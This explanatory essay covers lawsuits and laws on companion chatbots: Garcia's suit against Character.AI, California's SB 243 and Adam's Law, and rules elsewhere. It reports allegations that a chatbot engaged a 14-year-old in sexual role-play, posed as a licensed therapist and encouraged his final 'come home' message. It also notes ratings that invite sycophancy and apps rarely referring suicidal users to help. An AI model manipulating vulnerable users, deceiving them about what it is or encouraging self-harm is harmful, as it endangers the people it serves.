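Courts and legislatures have begun to decide what duties chatbot operators have to their users, without waiting for clinical trials in which suicide attempts are measured as an outcome. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Florida, sued the company behind Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. A year later, California passed one of the first laws on companion chatbots.

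### A service made of characters

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, engineers who had worked on the chatbot LaMDA at Google, founded Character.AI in 2021. Anyone with an account can make a character by giving it a personality, a greeting and some sample conversations, and can then publish it for others to talk to. Many characters imitate celebrities or people from films, books and games.

The operator of a general assistant such as ChatGPT chooses its personality, whereas a Character.AI character may have been written by a stranger. The company can still apply its own model, rules and filters to every character, but role-play makes the rules harder to apply because a convincing character stays in its role and a good reply to a suicidal user often has to leave it. For example, a chatbot playing a medieval queen may help a user by asking whether he is thinking of killing himself and giving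 him the number of a crisis line, but doing so interrupts the scene.

Character.AI users rate replies from one to four stars, and each rating mainly affects the character that gave the reply. This creates much the same risk of sycophancy as ChatGPT's thumbs-up button.

Character.AI's income depends more on users' attachment than directly on the time they spend chatting. According to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, the company had 20 million monthly users in early 2025 and revenue of about $30 million a year, or $1.50 per user. If all of that revenue had come from subscriptions at $9.99 a month, about 250,000 people would have been paying, or one user in 80. Long conversations cost money to run, but the people who have them are presumably the most likely to subscribe.

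### Sewell Setzer and his mother's suit

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI soon after he turned 14 in April 2023, and his mental health then declined sharply, according to the complaint as summarised in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. He died by suicide in February 2024.

Garcia described her allegations to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025). She said that chatbots on the platform engaged her son in sexual role-play, and that his companion presented itself as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist. According to her testimony, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human when he confided suicidal thoughts, and the platform had no way to alert an adult. She also said the company had marketed the app as safe for children 12 and over.

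Shortly before he died, Sewell told a character based on Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*, that he could "come home" to her, and the character encouraged him. A filter that scored each message separately would probably have passed this exchange, because on its own it reads like a scene from a romance. Someone who had read his earlier messages about suicide might have recognized the danger at once.

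Garcia told the senators that the company had called her son's last messages from that night trade secrets and refused to show them to her.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the product. Her claims included product liability and negligence, as did those the Raines later brought against OpenAI.

### What the judge decided in May 2025

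The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. Conway let most of the claims go ahead on 21 May 2025 but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Legal Newsline reported.

The judge treated the app as a product for product liability claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app." A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, and the character's reply about coming home is clearly an expression. Most of what matters in a crisis is harder to classify. Garcia could argue that the design was defective because it kept the character in role after a child had mentioned suicide. The company could answer that this was really a complaint about the character's words. A trial would have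 had to settle which description was right.

Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, and she declined to dismiss Google from the case. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, the judge found the allegations that Google had given substantial help and knew about the dangers sufficient.

### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

The defendants had also relied on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the power of governments and courts to punish speech. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech "at this stage". *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reported her view that the companies had failed to explain why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. But she allowed Character.AI to invoke its users' right to receive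 speech.

Critics thought the ruling was too quick. The free speech organisation FIRE argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers make expressive decisions when they train and fine-tune a model, and that the model's output conveys those decisions to the user. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised the ruling. Video games are the obvious comparison, because their characters also respond to the player. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that video games are protected speech and struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors.

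The Tech Justice Law Project replies that the output is a product of probabilities and lacks the human intention that expression requires. This reply is weak when applied to training, because the people who wrote InstructGPT's rating instructions intended its answers to have some qualities and not others. But FIRE's argument has a drawback for developers, because a company that calls a character's replies its own expression can less easily blame them on the user or on whoever wrote the character.

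First Amendment protection for chatbot output would not end every case, since American courts award damages for some speech, such as defamation and fraud. It would make claims about a chatbot's words much harder to win, but would leave claims about age checks and alerts largely unaffected.

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the words "at this stage" left Conway free to change her mind. The case settled before she had to revisit the question or an appeals court ruled on it, so other judges can follow her reasoning or ignore it.

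### Settlement, an age limit and bankruptcy

Character.AI changed its product before the case ended. In December 2024 it introduced a separate model with stricter filters for under-18s, along with a notice after an hour of continuous use. In October 2025 it decided to end open-ended chat for minors. techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a copy of a report by The Verge, describes how the company limited teenagers to two hours a day, then closed the chats to them by 25 November. The company estimated users' ages partly from the kinds of characters they talked to. Minors could still read their old conversations and make videos.

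Ending chat for minors is a policy decision, although enforcing it requires a classifier. It is also blunt, since it does nothing for a suicidal 19-year-old and cut teenagers off within a month from characters they had come to depend on. The company did at least reduce their chat hours first.

On 7 January 2026, Garcia and the defendants told the court that they had agreed to settle. They had 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. They did not publish the terms. No jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death, so Garcia's allegations remain unproven.

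Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company owed more than $50 million and also cited high development costs (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*), so the lawsuits were probably only one cause. It is still operating while it looks for a buyer. Disney has offered $20 million for a licence to its technology. Disney had earlier demanded that Character.AI remove all Disney characters because some of the company's chatbots were allegedly dangerous to children.

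The bankruptcy shows a limit of lawsuits as a safety measure. A family that sues now must compete with the company's other creditors, and the threat of damages does little to deter a start-up with almost nothing left to lose. Google's presence among the defendants may therefore have mattered a good deal to the families who settled.

### What SB 243 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers chatbots that give human-like answers, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants in speakers.

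California's law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, not by how the company advertises it. ChatGPT seems to fit this definition because it remembers its users and comforts them, although an analysis for the California Legislature contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with companion services such as Replika.

| Subject | What the operator must do | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice | Say clearly that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled | All users |
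| Suicide protocol | Maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish the details | All users |
| Suitability | Disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | All users |
| Minors | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user of this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and suggestions | Users the operator knows are minors |
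| Annual report | From July 2027, give the state's Office of Suicide Prevention the number of crisis referrals and a description of its protocols, which the office then publishes | The public |
| Lawsuits | Pay actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Anyone injured by a violation |

The suicide protocol is the core of the law, but its wording is awkward. Operators must report on how they "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Read literally, this would discourage operators from letting a chatbot ask a user directly about suicidal thoughts, which mental health first aid recommends. The legislature presumably meant to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, but a cautious company lawyer might still prefer a chatbot that shows a phone number and then stops responding.

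The annual report will also be hard to interpret. Suppose two apps each report 10,000 referrals, but users expressed suicidal thoughts in 11,000 conversations on the first app and 50,000 on the second. The first app missed 9% of those conversations and the second missed 80%, but the reports wouldn't show the difference. A July 2025 version of the bill came closer to measuring harm. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it would have required operators to count expressions of suicidal thoughts, including those the chatbot had prompted, and to undergo regular outside audits. Legislators removed both requirements before the bill passed.

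### One conversation under the law

Suppose a 15-year-old in California tells a companion app that she is 19, then chats with a character written by another user, a soldier who calls her his beloved. The operator must already have a published suicide-prevention protocol and a notice about suitability for minors. If the character could pass for a real person, the operator must also tell her that it is artificial. None of the duties towards minors apply, because the operator does not know that she is one.

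SB 243 does not define an expression of suicidal thoughts. If a user writes that nobody would notice if she were gone, whether that counts depends on the operator's protocol and perhaps, eventually, on a judge. The law calls for "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal thoughts but does not name any.

Half an hour later she writes plainly that she is thinking about killing herself. The operator must now refer her to a crisis service. It need not ask whether she has a plan, take the soldier out of character, show the conversation to a person, tell her parents or check whether she called the service. If the soldier replies that he will wait for her, the operator may have broken the law by failing to maintain an adequate protocol for preventing such replies, but the law does not quite require it to prevent every one.

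She has been chatting for three hours. A known minor would see a reminder to take a break, but she doesn't. If she were harmed, she or her family could sue, but they would have to show that the violation caused the injury. The Raines face the same difficulty.

### Adam's Law

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, *AB 1064* (2025). It would have banned companion chatbots for children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of, among other things, encouraging self-harm. Since almost any language model might encourage self-harm under some prompt, the bill could have amounted to a ban on all companion chatbots for children.

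Newsom promised another attempt and signed it on 10 September 2026. The new law, SB 1119, is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), would change the evening in Fresno considerably:

| Moment | SB 243 in 2026 | Adam's Law from July 2027 |
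|---|---|---|
| She claims to be 19 | The operator may take her word for it | It must determine her age by a method set in law, usually a signal from her device or app store, or protect every user as a child |
| The soldier calls her his beloved | No rule | It must take reasonable measures to prevent expressions of romantic interest |
| An hour passes | No rule | The session ends, unless a parent has changed the limit |
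| She says she is thinking about suicide | It must refer her to a crisis service | It must do the same, and try to prevent the soldier from discouraging her from telling an adult |
| She describes a plan for that night | The same referral | If it finds the threat credible and imminent, it must notify a linked parent or offer her a direct connection to a crisis line |
| It learns that she has seriously harmed herself because of the chats | No rule | It must tell a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years |

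Under the law, an operator that detects a threat of self-harm can either alert a parent or connect the child to a crisis line, though Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents. The duty to notify a linked parent does not apply if doing so would risk serious harm to the child.

Several other provisions appear to address the families' complaints. By default, a child's chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to the next. Operators must also try to prevent chatbots from claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support, or flattering the child excessively. The duty to preserve conversations would help a parent in Garcia's position, though California's existing privacy rules still govern access to them.

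Adam's Law also restores the independent audits that were dropped from SB 243. The first are due by 2029, but companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Character.AI hoped to reach $50 million in 2025, a tenth of the threshold. The exemption spares small companies a large expense, but it also delays audits of some of the riskiest companion apps.

Adam's Law may also leave a gap between the old duties and the new ones. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so those duties appear to lapse on 1 January 2027, six months before most of their replacements start. Unless the legislature corrects this, operators in the first half of 2027 would have no duty under either law to remind a child to take a break.

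### Rules elsewhere

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, two months before California's. Like California's, it requires a protocol for suicidal users and a referral to crisis services. Companies must remind all users, including adults, at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human. The main difference is that only the state's attorney general can sue under New York's law, for up to $15,000 a day, so families cannot bring a case under it. One public office may apply the rules more consistently than many private lawyers, but it can pursue only a limited number of companies.

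To keep children away from sexual and self-harm material, Australia requires companion services to check users' ages before allowing chats that could include it. The requirement comes from industry codes that the country's online safety regulator registered in September 2025 and that took effect in March 2026. Companies that ignore the regulator's directions risk fines of up to A$49.5 million.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules that would require a human employee to take over the conversation when a user explicitly mentions suicide. The company would also have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Neither Californian law requires a person to step in. The Chinese proposal would address the worry that chatbots respond poorly to people in crisis, but a service the size of ChatGPT would need thousands of trained staff to comply.

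In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Garcia testified in the Senate five days later. She asked Congress to require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols, to ban romantic output for children and to leave state liability laws intact. The following month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

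In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. The order also proposed a national law that would override many state rules but spare those protecting children. Under that proposal, Adam's Law would be less likely to be overridden than the parts of SB 243 that protect adults.

### Age checks, template protocols and thin evidence

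A law that applies only to known minors gives operators a reason not to find out who is a minor. Adam's Law removes that incentive, but operators then have to collect more information or treat adults as children. Estimating age from behaviour, as Character.AI and OpenAI have done, also misclassifies some adults as minors and some minors as adults. Suppose that 2 million of an app's 20 million users are minors, and that its model classifies 90% of each group correctly. The model would flag 1.8 million minors and 1.8 million adults, and miss 200,000 minors. Those adults would then have to prove their age or accept a child's version.

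An age signal from the phone avoids some of this, because a parent can set the age once for every app. It fails when a child borrows an adult's phone. Operators can also protect everyone by default, which makes age checks less important. That works well for crisis referrals, which adults need too, but rather poorly for a two-hour daily limit.

The fear that operators will comply with SB 243 by template is well founded, because an operator could copy a competitor's protocol, add a pop-up with a phone number and publish the result. Clinicians can now compare the protocols, which companies used to keep private, but a protocol does not show how often the chatbot departs from it. Under Adam's Law, risk assessments must describe the operator's own tests, and auditors will examine the evidence that the operator's safeguards work, but the public will see only a summary of each audit.

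There is little evidence that the required measures help. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a crisis intervention framework called QPR ("Question, Persuade, and Refer"), in which a helper asks about suicidal thoughts, persuades the person to accept help, and then refers them. SB 243 requires only the referral. That may be enough for someone who did not know that crisis lines existed, but someone who is afraid to call probably needs the persuasion more. The evidence for break reminders is no stronger, because OpenAI's figures on them had no comparison group.

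A legislature can reasonably require a precaution that imposes little burden before anyone has proved that it works, and showing a crisis number imposes almost none. This defence is weaker for Adam's Law because it takes away a chatbot's memory and cuts off conversations, so some teenagers may lose support that they valued.

### Enforcement and results so far

California has no figures to publish yet, because operators' first reports are not due until July 2027. The best-known enforcement actions against Character.AI rely on older laws. Kentucky sued in January 2026, mainly under its consumer protection law. Its attorney general alleges that the company designed its characters to attract children and that it put engagement ahead of their wellbeing. Pennsylvania sued in May over characters that allegedly posed as licensed doctors.

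Ten months after SB 243 took effect, Liao and colleagues reported that, in independent tests, companion apps rarely referred simulated users with suicidal thoughts to crisis help. This does not prove a violation, because the law protects users in California and the researchers may have tested the apps from elsewhere. But if Californians receive the same replies, these apps are failing to meet SB 243's clearest requirement.

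Researchers could check this fairly cheaply by running the same simulated conversations through accounts in California, New York and a state with no such law, then repeating them after July 2027. If referrals were more common where the law required them, the law would be the likely reason. If they were equally common in all three states, the result would be harder to interpret, because a company might apply the strictest state's rules to all its users.
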